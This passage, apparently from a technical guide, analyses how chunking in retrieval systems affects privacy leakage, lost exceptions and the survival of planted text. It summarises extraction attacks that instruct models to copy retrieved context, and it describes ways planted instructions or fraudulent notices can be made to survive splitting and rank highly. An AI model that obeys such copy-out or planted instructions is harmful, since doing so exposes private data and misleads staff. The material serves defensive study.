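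A model may leak private text from its prompt even when it refuses to reveal it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) placed short secrets in the prompts of eight commercial models and then made ordinary requests. An attack program used the answers to reconstruct two-digit secrets almost perfectly and four-digit secrets exactly 82% of the time, although the models refused to reveal them when asked directly. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them to hide it and asked for a story. A second model could pick out the secret word from the story, partly because the first had avoided it. The effect disappeared in short texts such as jokes. These experiments used tiny secrets in controlled conditions, so they don't show that a stranger could recover a medical history this way. Given the results, though, it is unwise to assume that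 private text is safe once it is in the prompt.

Chunk size affects how often that happens. Suppose the meeting minutes give a new deadline and mention the operation g tokens later. The two items share a chunk if the passage that runs from one to the other stays whole. That passage is g + 1 tokens long, so with chunks of L tokens and no overlap, the earlier formula for whole passages gives

$$P=1-\frac{g}{L}\qquad (g<L)$$

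and zero for items further apart. For g = 150, that is 71% with 512-token chunks, 41% with 256-token chunks and zero with 128-token chunks.

An overlap of o tokens raises the chance to (L − g)/(L − o), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance without overlap and, in brackets, with an overlap of a quarter of the chunk.

| Distance between items | 512-token chunks | 256-token chunks | 128-token chunks |
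|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 90% (100%) | 80% (100%) | 61% (81%) |
| 150 tokens | 71% (94%) | 41% (55%) | 0% (0%) |
| 400 tokens | 22% (29%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

Overlap that keeps a payment rule in the same chunk as its exception also puts medical details in the same chunk as a deadline. An engineer who adds overlap to preserve the rule should expect more private text in prompts.

The formula treats each item as a single point, but a chunk may contain only part of a longer private passage. If the remark about the operation is 40 tokens long and starts 150 tokens after the deadline, a 512-token chunk contains at least its first word 71% of the time and the whole remark 63% of the time. Part of a password may be useless to a reader, while the first few words of a remark about someone's health may be enough to reveal private information.

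### The same amount of text in smaller pieces

The table, which seems to favour small chunks, covers only one chunk at a time, but systems usually retrieve several. Engineers who shrink the chunks also tend to retrieve more of them so that the model still has enough text. A prompt with room for 2,048 tokens of retrieved text can hold four 512-token chunks, eight 256-token chunks or sixteen 128-token chunks. The deadline and the operation can then end up in the same prompt, even if they are in separate chunks.

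Let q be the chance that the search also retrieves the operation when it lies in a different chunk from the deadline. Given that the search has found the deadline, the chance that both reach the prompt is

$$D=P+(1-P)\,q$$

With 512-token chunks and no overlap, D is at least 71%. With 128-token chunks, P is zero and D equals q. The smaller chunks are therefore safer if q is below 71%, and may be worse if q is higher.

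The value of q depends on the collection and the question. In a large archive, a stray remark about surgery would probably score badly against a question about deadlines, and many other chunks would compete for the sixteen places, so small chunks should help. They help much less if both passages and the question name the same person, and not at all if the user limits the search to one short document. For example, 1,500 tokens of meeting minutes make twelve 128-token chunks or three 512-token chunks, so a search that returns up to sixteen of the small chunks or four of the large ones returns the entire document.

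If the number of tokens in each prompt is fixed, chunk size doesn't change the average fraction of the collection exposed. A system that puts 2,048 tokens from a T-token collection in each prompt exposes 2,048/T of the collection per question, whether the tokens come in four chunks or sixteen. Large chunks bring in text near the answer, while small chunks bring in more text that resembles the question. An engineer can reduce the total only by putting less text in the prompt. Retrieving five 128-token chunks instead of five 512-token chunks does this, because the prompt receives 640 tokens instead of 2,560, but cutting the five larger chunks down to 640 tokens in total would reduce it by the same amount.

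Small chunks also make private text easier to find for someone who is looking for it. In a 512-token chunk of project business, one sentence about someone's surgery has little influence on the embedding. In a 60-token chunk, it may dominate the embedding, so a colleague who asks "Who is having surgery?" is more likely to retrieve it. Dilution in large chunks makes a needed clause harder to retrieve, but it also gives a private remark some accidental protection. Relying on that protection would be reckless, since a keyword search finds "surgery" in a chunk of any size.

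### What extraction experiments measured

These calculations predict what reaches the prompt. How much a user can then get the model to repeat is a matter for experiment.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied chunk size directly in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*. They built a collection from 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. A keyword search retrieved text for 230 old questions from a public question set. Each question came with an instruction to copy out all the preceding text in the prompt. The chunking tests used Mistral-Instruct-7B, a small open model of the time.

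An experiment tested retrieval of one, two, four or eight chunks, with six maximum chunk lengths for each number and 128 to 4,096 tokens of retrieved text in total. Leakage was measured as the number of characters in the answer that matched the retrieved text in unbroken stretches. Increasing either the chunk length or the number of chunks, with the other held fixed, always increased leakage.

With a fixed context budget of 4,096 tokens, a single chunk leaked significantly more than eight chunks of 512 tokens. Qi and colleagues suggest that a continuous passage is easier for a model to follow and therefore to copy. When a chunk ended mid-sentence, the model tended to invent a continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk.

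They then compared fixed-size splitting with a splitter that cut only at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. The attack recovered more text with the sentence-based splits in all four combinations of chunk number and length they tested. This conflicts with the usual advice on quality, since Bennani and Moslonka recommend splitting by sentence as the default.

Cutting sentences in half would still be a poor defence. It makes answers to legitimate questions worse, and its benefit came from a weakness of one small model released in 2023. The experiment's default settings also limited each answer to 512 tokens. If that limit applied to the chunking tests, the model could have repeated at most about an eighth of a 4,096-token context, so a model with a higher limit might leak far more in every setting. Qi and colleagues found that simple instructions were also weak protection. Telling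 a different model, Llama 3 8B, not to repeat the context reduced the share of text recovered from 88.9% to 87.6%.

#### Later tests of how much text to retrieve

*ALDEN* (2026) retrieved one, three, five, seven or nine chunks from a health collection and sent 250 attack queries. All three leakage measures rose with the number of chunks retrieved (k) and fell when the system required a higher similarity score before returning a chunk. A minimum score is useful because it makes k an upper limit. When k is nine, a question with one good match then brings only that chunk into the prompt, instead of adding eight loosely related ones.

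*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found a less regular pattern when it varied how much private content was available to several assistants, including a retrieval system with two or five items. More content did not steadily increase leakage, and the effect depended strongly on the model's supplier. The amount stored and the amount placed in the prompt are different things, which may explain part of the disagreement with *ALDEN*.

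*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering six attacks, fourteen models and four collections, but it did not vary chunking. Every document was one chunk, with no overlap, and each query returned five chunks. Each attack had 200 queries, so it could extract at most 1,000 different documents.

They found that leakage is roughly the product of two rates: the share of those 1,000 places that the attacker fills with new documents, and the share of queries in which the model obeys the instruction to copy. On Gemini 3 Flash, an attack called PoR reached 88.4% of the possible Enron e-mails and the model obeyed every time. The measured leakage was 88.3%. On DeepSeek-V3, the same attack reached 75.4% but the model obeyed only 12% of the time, which gives a product of 9%. The measured leakage was 6.8%.

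The product can help in thinking about chunk size, though nobody has tested this use of it. If k and both rates stay the same, halving the chunk length halves the text an attacker gets from each successful query. If the system instead retrieves a fixed amount of text per query, halving the length doubles the number of chunks, so the attacker gets just as much text. The rates may also change with chunk length, and *LeakDojo* offers no evidence on how.

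Another result casts doubt on whether broken sentences offer an advantage today. Zhang and colleagues report that once a model obeys the instruction to copy, it usually copies complete chunks. However, their chunks were whole documents, so they didn't test text that stopped mid-sentence.

Their main measure would miss much of the harm described in this section. It counts a chunk as leaked when the answer reproduces more than half of it, by a standard measure of overlapping words. If an answer reveals only a 12-token phone number from a 512-token chunk, the overlap is about 2%, and the test records no leak. The output filter in *LeakDojo* can miss similar leaks because it blocks answers that closely resemble the retrieved text as a whole. An auditor worried about salaries or passwords needs to search the answers for those items and count them.

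*LeakDojo* also tested components that many systems add after retrieval. A reranker hardly changed leakage. A summariser, which condenses the chunks before the model sees them, reduced leakage significantly but made the answers less faithful to the sources. This may be a good trade-off for a system that answers simple factual questions, but it would be a bad one for the expenses policy, where a summary might drop the exception.

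### Picking a size

The total amount of retrieved text matters at every chunk size, so it makes sense to set that first. Bennani and Moslonka advise caution beyond about 2,500 tokens because answer quality drops sharply past that point in their tests. Keeping the total low therefore helps both quality and privacy. OpenAI's default settings can put 8,000 tokens in the prompt, as ten chunks of 800 tokens.

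Within the budget, very small chunks tend to give worse results. NVIDIA tested chunks of 128 to 2,048 tokens with 15% overlap. According to an AI-generated summary, the smallest and largest chunks generally did worse than medium-sized ones, and simple factual questions did best at 256 to 512 tokens on two of the collections. Complex questions benefited from larger chunks or whole pages. *Rethinking Chunk Size for Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) also found that the best size depends on the documents and the embedding model, so a size that worked on another collection is only a starting point.

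For a collection of minutes, e-mails and other files where private remarks can appear anywhere, a reasonable first configuration is up to eight 256-token chunks, cut at sentence ends, with little overlap and a minimum similarity score. The engineer can then check what text real questions add to the prompt, and try fewer chunks before trying smaller ones. This order is supported only indirectly, by the arithmetic above, one chunking experiment with an old model, and studies of answer quality that did not measure leakage.

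### Facts that are sensitive only together

Some disclosures come from combining facts that are harmless on their own. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) calls this the mosaic effect, citing a 2005 article by Pozen.

*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how an AI agent might identify someone from public posts. Someone shares a conference's acceptance e-mail with the personal details covered up and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post, the same person praises the food near campus, and the platform displays their city. An agent can compare these clues with the conference's public list of accepted papers and might identify the author, even though no single source does.

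A rough calculation shows how easily a few facts can identify an employee without a name. Consider a firm with 2,000 employees, where 5% work in the Leeds office, 10% work part-time and 2% returned from sick leave this spring. If these facts are unrelated, the probability that a randomly chosen employee fits all three is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. For an employee who does fit, the expected number of others who also fit is 0.2, and the chance that there are none is about 82%. A remark about "a part-time colleague in Leeds who came back from sick leave in spring" therefore probably identifies one person.

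No chunk size prevents a user from combining three facts that together disclose someone's illness. A large chunk may contain all three, and if the chunks are small, all three facts may still appear among the top sixteen. If the system returns only one small chunk per question, the user can ask three questions. Labels don't prevent the disclosure either, because under the strictest-label rule, a text that combines three facts all staff may read is also one all staff may read.

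Removing names before indexing leaves much of the problem unsolved. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies this in medical question answering, where a rare diagnosis and a few personal circumstances can identify a patient. In one of its examples, an answer about a patient's care after leaving hospital mentions untreated depression, living in a car without a fridge for injectable medicine, and a refusal to involve the family. A more careful answer gives useful advice with far less detail about the patient, recommending proper medicine storage, a reliable support system and attention to emotional well-being.

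Guan and colleagues measured how often models made such disclosures. Med42-v2-8B, a medical model, had a leakage rate of 72.8% without protection. Training it on examples of careful answers lowered the rate to 38.9% and raised its usefulness score from 3.87 to 4.25 out of 5. Adding random noise to its choice of words lowered leakage further, to 20.5%, but usefulness fell to 3.03. These rates probably overstate everyday leakage, because the benchmark pairs each private fact with a question that the fact helps to answer. But they suggest that how a model writes its answer can matter more than chunk length.

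Protection against combinations has to consider several answers together. *MosaicLeaks* does this for research agents that read private files and search the public web. During training, a second model receives only the agent's outgoing searches and tries to infer the private information from them. The agent loses reward for searches that, combined with earlier ones, make the inference easier. A company could apply this idea to its own search system by reviewing everything a user has received in a session. That would be a new use of the method, and it would fail against someone who spreads the questions over several weeks or accounts.

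### Redaction before and after retrieval

When private details should never appear in answers, the surest remedy is to remove them. Where a system removes them determines how many copies of the original remain and how much text is available to the detector.

| Where redaction happens | Where the original remains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before indexing | The source file | Every reader loses the detail, including those who need it |
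| Between retrieval and the prompt | The source file, the index and the embeddings | The detector sees only isolated chunks, and every query takes longer |
| On the finished answer | All of these, and the prompt | It catches only details that appear in a recognisable form |

*Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) argues for redacting documents before indexing them, for two reasons. First, companies often send raw documents to outside embedding services and databases, so private text can leak before anyone asks a question. Second, later filtering can't remove the risk once raw documents have entered the prompt. A filter between retrieval and the prompt avoids the second objection if it misses nothing.

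Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared the options in the first and last rows of the table. They applied six anonymisation methods to 800 news articles, Enron e-mails and European court cases before indexing, or to the model's answers. Where they anonymised the text could significantly affect both privacy and usefulness. They didn't test redaction between retrieval and the prompt, which most systems with different classes of reader would need.

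The method of redaction also affects how useful the text remains. Bodea and colleagues found that usefulness suffered less when they replaced a name with a label such as "PERSON" than when a language model rewrote the text or made up substitute details. A label keeps the sentence readable, but it replaces every name with the same word, so nobody can tell the people in a document apart or find the minutes by asking about a colleague by name.

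The system should remove passwords and access keys before indexing, because no reader should receive them in an answer. If one is already in the index, its owner should change it, because backups, logs and stored answers may hold further copies.

#### Identifiers cut in half

If a system splits a document before it scans for private details, a chunk boundary may cut an identifier in two. An eleven-digit phone number might end up as five digits in one chunk and six in the next. A detector that matches eleven-digit numbers misses both parts. If the search then retrieves both chunks, the prompt contains all eleven digits.

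An identifier of m tokens has m − 1 places where a cut would break it. With fixed-size chunks of L tokens and no overlap, the chance that a cut falls in one of them is

$$P_{\text{cut}}=\frac{m-1}{L}$$

The chance that the splitter breaks a 12-token bank account number is 2.1% with 512-token chunks and 8.6% with 128-token chunks. In a collection of 10,000 such numbers, it would break about 215 at the larger size and 859 at the smaller. Smaller chunks therefore keep more private text out of the answer but also hide more of it from a detector that runs after the split.

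Overlap does not solve this. With 512-token chunks and a 64-token overlap, every 12-token number appears whole in at least one chunk, where the detector can remove it. But one chunk's end and the next chunk's start now fall at different places in the text. Each can break a number, and the broken copies stay in the index. By the same reasoning, about 4.9% of the numbers leave a broken copy, more than twice the share without overlap. Splitting at sentence ends prevents most of these cuts, though a splitter that treats every full stop as the end of a sentence may cut an e-mail address.

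A boundary can also separate an identifier from the words that explain it. One chunk may end with "Account number" and the next begin with eight digits. On their own, the digits could be a date or an order number, so a detector tuned to avoid false positives may not flag them.

Bodea and colleagues avoided these problems by anonymising whole documents before splitting them, so they did not measure how often the problems occur. Other systems can also scan before splitting, even when some readers need the original details. The system records where each private detail starts and ends in the whole document, then splits the text and copies those positions to the chunks, including the positions of partial details at the edges. When someone asks a question, the system masks the marked text unless that person needs it. Chunk size no longer affects which identifiers the detector can recognise, because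 the scan comes before the split. The index still contains the originals, so it needs the same protection as the source files.

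## Keeping rules and warnings with the text that explains them

Redaction protects people by removing text, but a rule needs to stay with the text around it because it can become dangerous on its own. For example, the handbook's permission to pay invoices under £500 is unsafe without the exception for new bank details.

### Four ways to lose context

Chunking can separate a permission from its exception. Redgate, a maker of database software, gives the example of a refund policy in which one chunk contains "Refunds are allowed" and the next contains "unless the ticket was purchased during a promotional sale". If the search returns only the first chunk, the model tells everyone they can get a refund. The same thing happens to the handbook when a splitter cuts it every 512 tokens without overlap, because the cut after token 1,536 falls inside the invoice exception.

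Chunking can separate an instruction from the condition that limits it. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes advice for patients recovering from nose surgery, who should start saline rinses once the splints are out, but not while they are bleeding. The warning often comes in the next sentence, so a chunk boundary can easily fall between it and the advice.

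Chunking can separate a retired procedure from the heading that marks it as superseded. Suppose the company keeps an old 1,500-token payment procedure under the heading "Superseded in March 2025". If the section starts a new chunk, 512-token splitting divides it into three chunks, and only the first contains the heading. The other two look like current instructions. Redgate describes a related problem in which a search returns several editions of a travel policy and the model cannot determine which one applies.

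Splitting a document can separate a quoted message from the warning that it is an example. Suppose a training document warns staff about a common fraud, then reproduces a message asking them to pay a supplier's invoice into a new account. If the splitter cuts between the warning and the message, an employee who asks how to pay that supplier may receive the fraudster's account number. This example is inferred from how retrieval works and doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

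In all four cases, the company itself chose to store the text, so a defence that checks where text came from may let all of it through. The quoted message can also cause a false alarm, because an injection detector that scores the chunk alone receives the same words as in a real fraud. If the detector blocks the chunk, staff lose part of their fraud training.

The author field doesn't reliably identify quoted examples either. If the trainer copied a real message, an outsider wrote it and the chunk is untrusted. If the trainer made the message up, the company wrote it and the chunk counts as trusted, although nobody should follow it. A separate field that marks quoted examples would cover both cases.

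### When the missing text is close by

An exception usually follows its rule within a sentence or two, so choosing better places to cut often keeps them together. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) describes a structure-aware splitter that starts a new chunk at each heading, then adds whole paragraphs, lists and tables until the chunk reaches 1,500 characters. It never cuts inside one of these blocks. It joins any chunk shorter than 100 characters to a neighbour, which is safe only if the two have the same label.

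The handbook's expenses policy is 500 tokens long, so a splitter that cuts at section boundaries can keep it in one 512-token chunk, with both the rule and its exception and none of the supplier's e-mail. If the limit is 128 tokens and the splitter ignores paragraphs within the section, it cuts after tokens 1,228, 1,356 and 1,484. The passage stays whole only because it happens to start at token 1,490. If it had started ten tokens earlier, the last cut would have split it.

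A splitter that keeps paragraphs whole won't separate the rule from its exception if both are in the same paragraph. But structure-aware splitting can't help if the exception is in a separate chapter on fraud, so the handbook's owner would have to repeat the exception next to the rule.

#### What overlap repairs and what it costs

Overlap can also keep nearby text together. As shown earlier, a 64-token overlap keeps the handbook's whole invoice passage in one 512-token chunk, which runs from token 1,345 to token 1,856.

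The overlap restores the invoice rule's meaning, but half of that chunk, 256 tokens, is the supplier's e-mail. The strictest-label rule therefore marks the whole chunk untrusted. No other chunk contains any of the invoice rule, so a system that acts only on trusted text would have no company policy for paying invoices.

Smaller chunks avoid this particular mixture. With 128-token chunks and the same overlap, one chunk contains the whole passage and no e-mail, but the chunk before it ends after the first 47 tokens of the passage, and the chunk after it begins with the last 34. Overlap adds a complete copy of the rule without removing the partial ones, so a question about small invoices might match an incomplete copy better than the complete one.

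Repeated text also takes up space in the prompt. Berdyugina and colleagues note that a search may return several near-identical chunks, leaving less room for new information. Overlap is therefore most useful inside long sections that share a label.

### When the missing text is further away

A 64-token overlap is too short to carry a heading through a 1,500-token procedure. With a heading path, the parser records the headings above each paragraph, and the system puts them in front of every chunk from that section. All three chunks of the retired procedure would then begin with something like "Finance procedures > Superseded in March 2025 > Paying suppliers".

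The heading path has to be in the text that the model reads. Some systems use it only to compute the embedding, which may help the search but gives the model no warning. The system should also keep the whole path. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) found that most of the retrieval benefit came from the first level of headings, and recommends adding just one level. Here, that would keep "Finance procedures" but drop the "Superseded" warning.

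It is safer to use the version field to exclude retired documents from ordinary searches, and to search them only when someone asks about past rules. A heading path also misses warnings in ordinary paragraphs, such as "The message below is a fraud."

#### Context written by a model

A language model can write the missing context. Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, give the example of a chunk that reports 3% revenue growth over the previous quarter without naming the company or the period. The AI company Anthropic introduced a remedy called contextual retrieval in September 2024, which works as follows:

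1. Split the document as usual.
2. Give a language model one chunk together with the whole document.
3. Ask it for a short text that places the chunk in the document, typically 50–100 tokens long.
4. Put this text in front of the chunk, then embed and index the two together.
5. Repeat for every chunk.

For the quoted fraud, a useful context sentence would be "This is an example of a fraudulent message, used in staff training." But a model asked only to place the chunk in its document might write "This passage comes from the finance training material", which is accurate but doesn't identify the message as fraudulent. An engineer who adds context for safety should ask the model specifically for exceptions, conditions, withdrawal dates and whether the text is a quotation. The comparisons below tested general context, not prompts like this.

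The method is expensive for long documents because the model rereads the whole document for every chunk. Mangla points out that total input grows with the square of document length unless the system can reuse earlier processing. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues estimated a cost of $9.60 to $14.73 for 10,000 documents in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026).

The added sentence can also be wrong, and a model that reads the whole handbook may copy restricted text into that sentence. The system should store the sentence separately from the original text so that it doesn't cite the model's summary as company policy.

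### Late chunking

Late chunking adds context to the embedding instead of the text. Many embedding models produce a vector for each token and then average these vectors, a step called mean pooling. An ordinary system splits the document first and runs each chunk through the model separately, so the vectors contain nothing from neighbouring chunks. Late chunking changes the order:

1. Run the whole document through an embedding model that accepts long texts. The vector for each token then reflects the text around it, including text that will end up in other chunks.
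2. Choose the chunk boundaries in the usual way.
3. Average the token vectors inside each chunk.

The embedding of chunk j is

$$v_j=\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}h_i(D)$$

where $C_j$ is the set of token positions in the chunk, $|C_j|$ is their number, and $h_i(D)$ is the vector for token i, computed from the whole document D. Ordinary chunking with mean pooling uses the same average but computes each token's vector from the chunk alone.

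With late chunking, a search for a company's results may find the sentence about 3% growth even though the company's name is in another chunk. But the chunk's text stays the same, so the model still isn't given the company's name. In the handbook, late chunking might help the search find the chunk with the payment permission, but that chunk would still end partway through the exception. Late chunking could even increase the risk from the retired procedure by making its later chunks easier to find while their text still lacks the word "superseded".

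Averaging also limits how much late chunking can reduce dilution. In the handbook's last 512-token chunk, 86% of the vectors in the average still come from the supplier's e-mail.

Three of the four embedding models that Merola and Singh list accept about 8,200 tokens, so longer documents have to be embedded in parts. If a document has mixed permissions, the system should embed each labelled part separately. Otherwise the pay table could influence the embeddings of chunks that all staff may search.

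### How the remedies compare

Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested retrieval with 951 questions on 200 Wikipedia articles and 4,303 questions on 1,585 research papers from the Qasper collection. They matched average chunk sizes at roughly 250 tokens, so that longer chunks couldn't explain a better result. Their score rises when the first ten results contain more of the needed evidence and rank it higher.

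Mangla published a plan before building the test indexes, then used 951 Qasper questions and 235 programming questions from the FreshStack collection. For Qasper, Mangla measured the share of needed paragraphs found within 512 tokens of retrieved text, and for FreshStack, the share of 1,024 retrieved tokens that came from relevant passages.

The table gives the change in each score, in points out of 100.

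| Change | Kuehlkamp and colleagues, Wikipedia | Kuehlkamp and colleagues, Qasper | Mangla, Qasper | Mangla, FreshStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-aware cuts instead of fixed windows | +4.1 | +1.9 | +7.5 | −2.9 |
| Heading path added | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Model-written context added | +3.0 | +1.6 | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| Late chunking instead of ordinary embedding | Not tested | Not tested | −11.4 | −0.5 |

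The figures in the context row are differences between published results, and their baselines differ. Kuehlkamp and colleagues added context to fixed windows, while Mangla compared added context with a heading path on structure-aware chunks. Mangla's heading-path results and the FreshStack result for late chunking are too small to distinguish from no effect.

In Kuehlkamp and colleagues' test, structure-aware chunks with no added text scored higher on both collections than fixed windows with model-written context. When the context counted towards a 512-token limit, it left less room for the original text, and fixed windows scored 16.7 on Wikipedia with it, against 18.7 without it.

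As a placebo, they also added heading paths from unrelated documents. Real paths scored 1.0 point higher than the placebo on Wikipedia and 1.6 points higher on Qasper, so the benefit came from the headings' content. Mangla suggests that heading paths mainly help distinguish documents in a search. This could explain why the paths made no detectable difference when each Qasper search covered only one paper.

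Anthropic claimed a much larger benefit for model-written context, with 35–49% fewer failures to retrieve the right text in the first 20 results. According to Kuehlkamp and colleagues, those figures come from an internal test that was not peer reviewed. In Mangla's results, the advantage of model-written context over a heading path depended on the rest of the system. It was 3.4 points on Qasper with a combined keyword and embedding search, and 0.1 points once a reranker reordered the results.

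Caspari and colleagues also found, at a larger scale, that late chunking and model-written context rarely beat simple splitting. They compared eight methods across three embedding models and collections of up to six million documents, mostly with 512-token chunks and a 25-token overlap. In one test with a million documents, plain token splitting found 94.0% of the relevant documents within the first 100 results. Adding the document title gave 94.3%, model-written context 93.9% and late chunking 88.8%. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement, but the more compute-intensive methods did no better on the harder collection.

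These results support structure-aware cuts as the default. Heading paths have a small and uncertain retrieval benefit, but they are worth adding because a model can't follow a "superseded" notice that it never receives, and no retrieval score captures that. However, they may make answers less accurate, as adding metadata to the model's prompt mostly did in work by Zerhoudi and colleagues that Mangla cites.

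### Measuring unsafe answers

These tests measured whether a search finds relevant text. Two of the studies also measured answer quality and found little difference. Merola and Singh saw no notable change in answer quality from model-written context, but their test had only 50 questions. Mangla found that answer scores on Qasper were equivalent to within five points, but calls this a weak check because the small model that wrote the answers scored about the same with almost every method. Neither study counted how many answers left out an exception.

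Ordinary tests can easily miss such answers. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, a 2025 paper, counts a wrong answer as a chunking error if fewer than 80% of the concepts in the question appear in the chunks that contain the correct answer. If an employee asks, "May I pay this £300 invoice without approval?", every concept in the question appears in the permission, so the chunking would pass this check even if it had cut off the exception.

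*MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems for language models, uses a stricter criterion. It counts a conditional rule as recovered only if the retrieved text includes both the behaviour and its condition, though the two may come from separate entries. It also checks whether the model applied the condition in its answer. An auditor could test the handbook the same way, by checking that any prompt with the £500 permission also includes the telephone confirmation.

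Gomez-Cabello and colleagues came closest to measuring unsafe answers. They asked four systems 30 common questions about recovery from nose surgery. The systems used the same model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, but split the reference text differently. Two doctors rated the answers, giving the lowest score to those that conflicted with accepted clinical practice.

| Splitting method | Answers in conflict with accepted practice |
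|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 15 of 30 |
| Grouping sentences by topic | 8 of 30 |
| Separate factual statements | 8 of 30 |
| Adaptive | 4 of 30 |

Gomez-Cabello and colleagues report that fixed-size cuts removed timing and safety conditions, while grouping by topic separated exceptions from their rules. Splitting the text into separate facts sometimes lost the words that limited an instruction. The adaptive method added sentences to a chunk while they stayed on the same topic, up to about 500 words, and gave each chunk a short generated heading.

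The difference between 15 and 4 is large, but better chunk boundaries may explain only part of it. The paper describes the fixed-size chunks inconsistently, as up to 1,000 characters in one place and 250 to 600 tokens in another. With five chunks per question, the adaptive system may have given the model more text. The study didn't test the generated headings separately, and the model is now old. A low rating also doesn't show that a missing exception caused the error. The paper proposes that future trials measure Safety-Clause Recall, the share of answers that include the exceptions and warning signs that apply, but it doesn't report this for its own 30 questions.

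### When the model has the exception and ignores it

Keeping a rule whole doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it correctly. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested documents that stated a true rule and its limits but could still mislead a model about questions outside those limits. In one example, a licence covers only certain parts of Android, but the model names it as the licence for most Android software.

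In a test of 240 cases where the rule did not cover the question, models gave the wrong answer suggested by the documents 70.8% of the time. When the rule did cover the question, models given the same documents answered correctly 84.7% of the time. The documents were designed to mislead, so ordinary policies should cause fewer errors. Re-indexing the test documents in shorter or longer chunks changed the error rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

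For 76.2% of the wrong answers, the same model, when asked directly, correctly judged that the rule didn't apply. Fan and colleagues used this ability in a two-step check. The model first lists the rules in the retrieved text and picks out those that cover the question, then answers using only those rules. This cut the error rate from 70.8% to 16.4%, but accuracy on questions that the rules did cover fell from 85.1% to 82.1%. The check needs one extra model call and raised average token use from 2,900 to 5,000.

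Fan and colleagues found that stating the limits of each rule more clearly, without changing the facts, helped almost as much, lowering the error rate to 22.6%. For the handbook, this would mean putting the exception in the same sentence as the permission: "Staff may pay supplier invoices under £500 without prior approval, unless the invoice gives new bank details."

The two-step check can only use limits that are in the retrieved text. If the prompt contains the £500 permission without the exception, a £300 invoice with new bank details appears to meet the rule, and the check will approve it.

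## How splitting affects whether planted text is retrieved

Text that an attacker plants in a collection goes through the same splitter as the company's own documents. Suppose the supplier's e-mail in the handbook contains a 60-token notice of new bank details, and the account belongs to a fraudster. The notice can mislead an employee only if the splitter keeps the account number in the same chunk as the words that explain it, and that chunk ranks among the top-k for a question somebody asks. Small chunks make the number more likely to be separated from its explanation, but they can also make it easier for the notice to rank in the top-k.

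### Surviving the split

The earlier formula for whole passages also applies to planted text. The table gives the chance that at least one fixed-size chunk contains the whole planted passage. The first figure is for chunks without overlap, and the figure in brackets is for chunks that overlap by a quarter of their size.

| Passage length | 512-token chunks | 256-token chunks | 128-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
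| 60 tokens | 88% (100%) | 77% (100%) | 54% (72%) |
| 120 tokens | 77% (100%) | 54% (71%) | 7% (9%) |

Splitting documents into 128-token chunks breaks up most 120-token passages, hostile and useful ones equally often. No chunk size breaks up hostile passages while leaving ordinary ones of the same length whole. Similarly, an overlap that keeps the handbook's invoice rule intact also keeps the fraudulent passage intact.

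Repeating the planted text easily defeats this kind of protection. If the 60-token notice appears three times at unrelated positions in a long document, the chance that at least one copy falls entirely within a 128-token chunk rises from 54% to 90%.

In a known file, whether the fraudulent notice is split depends on where the cuts fall. Suppose it occupies tokens 1,761 to 1,820 of the handbook. Plain 128-token splitting cuts it after token 1,792, leaving 32 tokens in one chunk and 28 in the next. If the engineer cuts at label changes first, as recommended earlier, the e-mail starts its own chunk at token 1,601, and the whole notice fits in the chunk from 1,729 to 1,856. Cutting at label changes is still the better method, because it gives the chunk an accurate "untrusted" label, which the company can act on. Splitting the notice would give no protection if the search returned both halves.

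In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) provided early evidence on whether planted instructions survive splitting and retrieval. They hid an instruction in a paragraph relevant to a question, mixed that paragraph with unrelated ones, and ran the text through a recursive splitter and a search. They ran 500 trials per setting and counted a trial as a success only if the complete instruction reached the prompt. Chunk size affected the success rate more than any other factor they varied.

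With chunks of 500 characters, or about 125 tokens, instructions designed to survive splitting and retrieval reached the prompt about 80% of the time. Hand-written instructions did worse, mainly because they contained line breaks, where a recursive splitter prefers to cut. Attackers can leave out line breaks, so this isn't a reliable defense. The test stopped before the model answered, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often the model followed the instructions.

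### Ranking high enough

Small chunks dilute a short passage less. A 40-token passage makes up 8% of a 512-token chunk and 31% of a 128-token chunk. Whether this helps the attacker depends on which part of the chunk resembles the question.

A rough model shows why. Suppose a chunk of L tokens contains m planted tokens, and treat its match with the question as a weighted average:

$$S\approx\frac{m}{L}\,a+\left(1-\frac{m}{L}\right)b$$

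where a is how well the planted text matches the question and b is how well the surrounding text does. Real embedding models don't combine text this neatly, because each word affects how the model represents its neighbours.

If a 40-token planted text (m = 40) is on topic (a = 0.6) and its surroundings are not (b = 0.1), shrinking the chunk from 512 to 128 tokens raises the chunk's score from 0.14 to 0.26. If the planted text is off topic (a = 0.1) and its surroundings are on topic (b = 0.6), the same change lowers the score from 0.56 to 0.44.

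The notice about bank details is an example of the first case, since it closely matches a question about paying that supplier. A command to forward somebody's messages is an example of the second, because hardly anyone asks a question that resembles it. Pasquini and colleagues observed the second effect when small chunks left less relevant text around their hidden instructions, which made the search less likely to select those chunks. Neither using larger chunks to dilute planted text nor using smaller ones is therefore good general advice.

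#### Text added to attract the search

Attackers can also add words that bring a passage closer to a question. Splitting can then separate the added words from the harmful ones.

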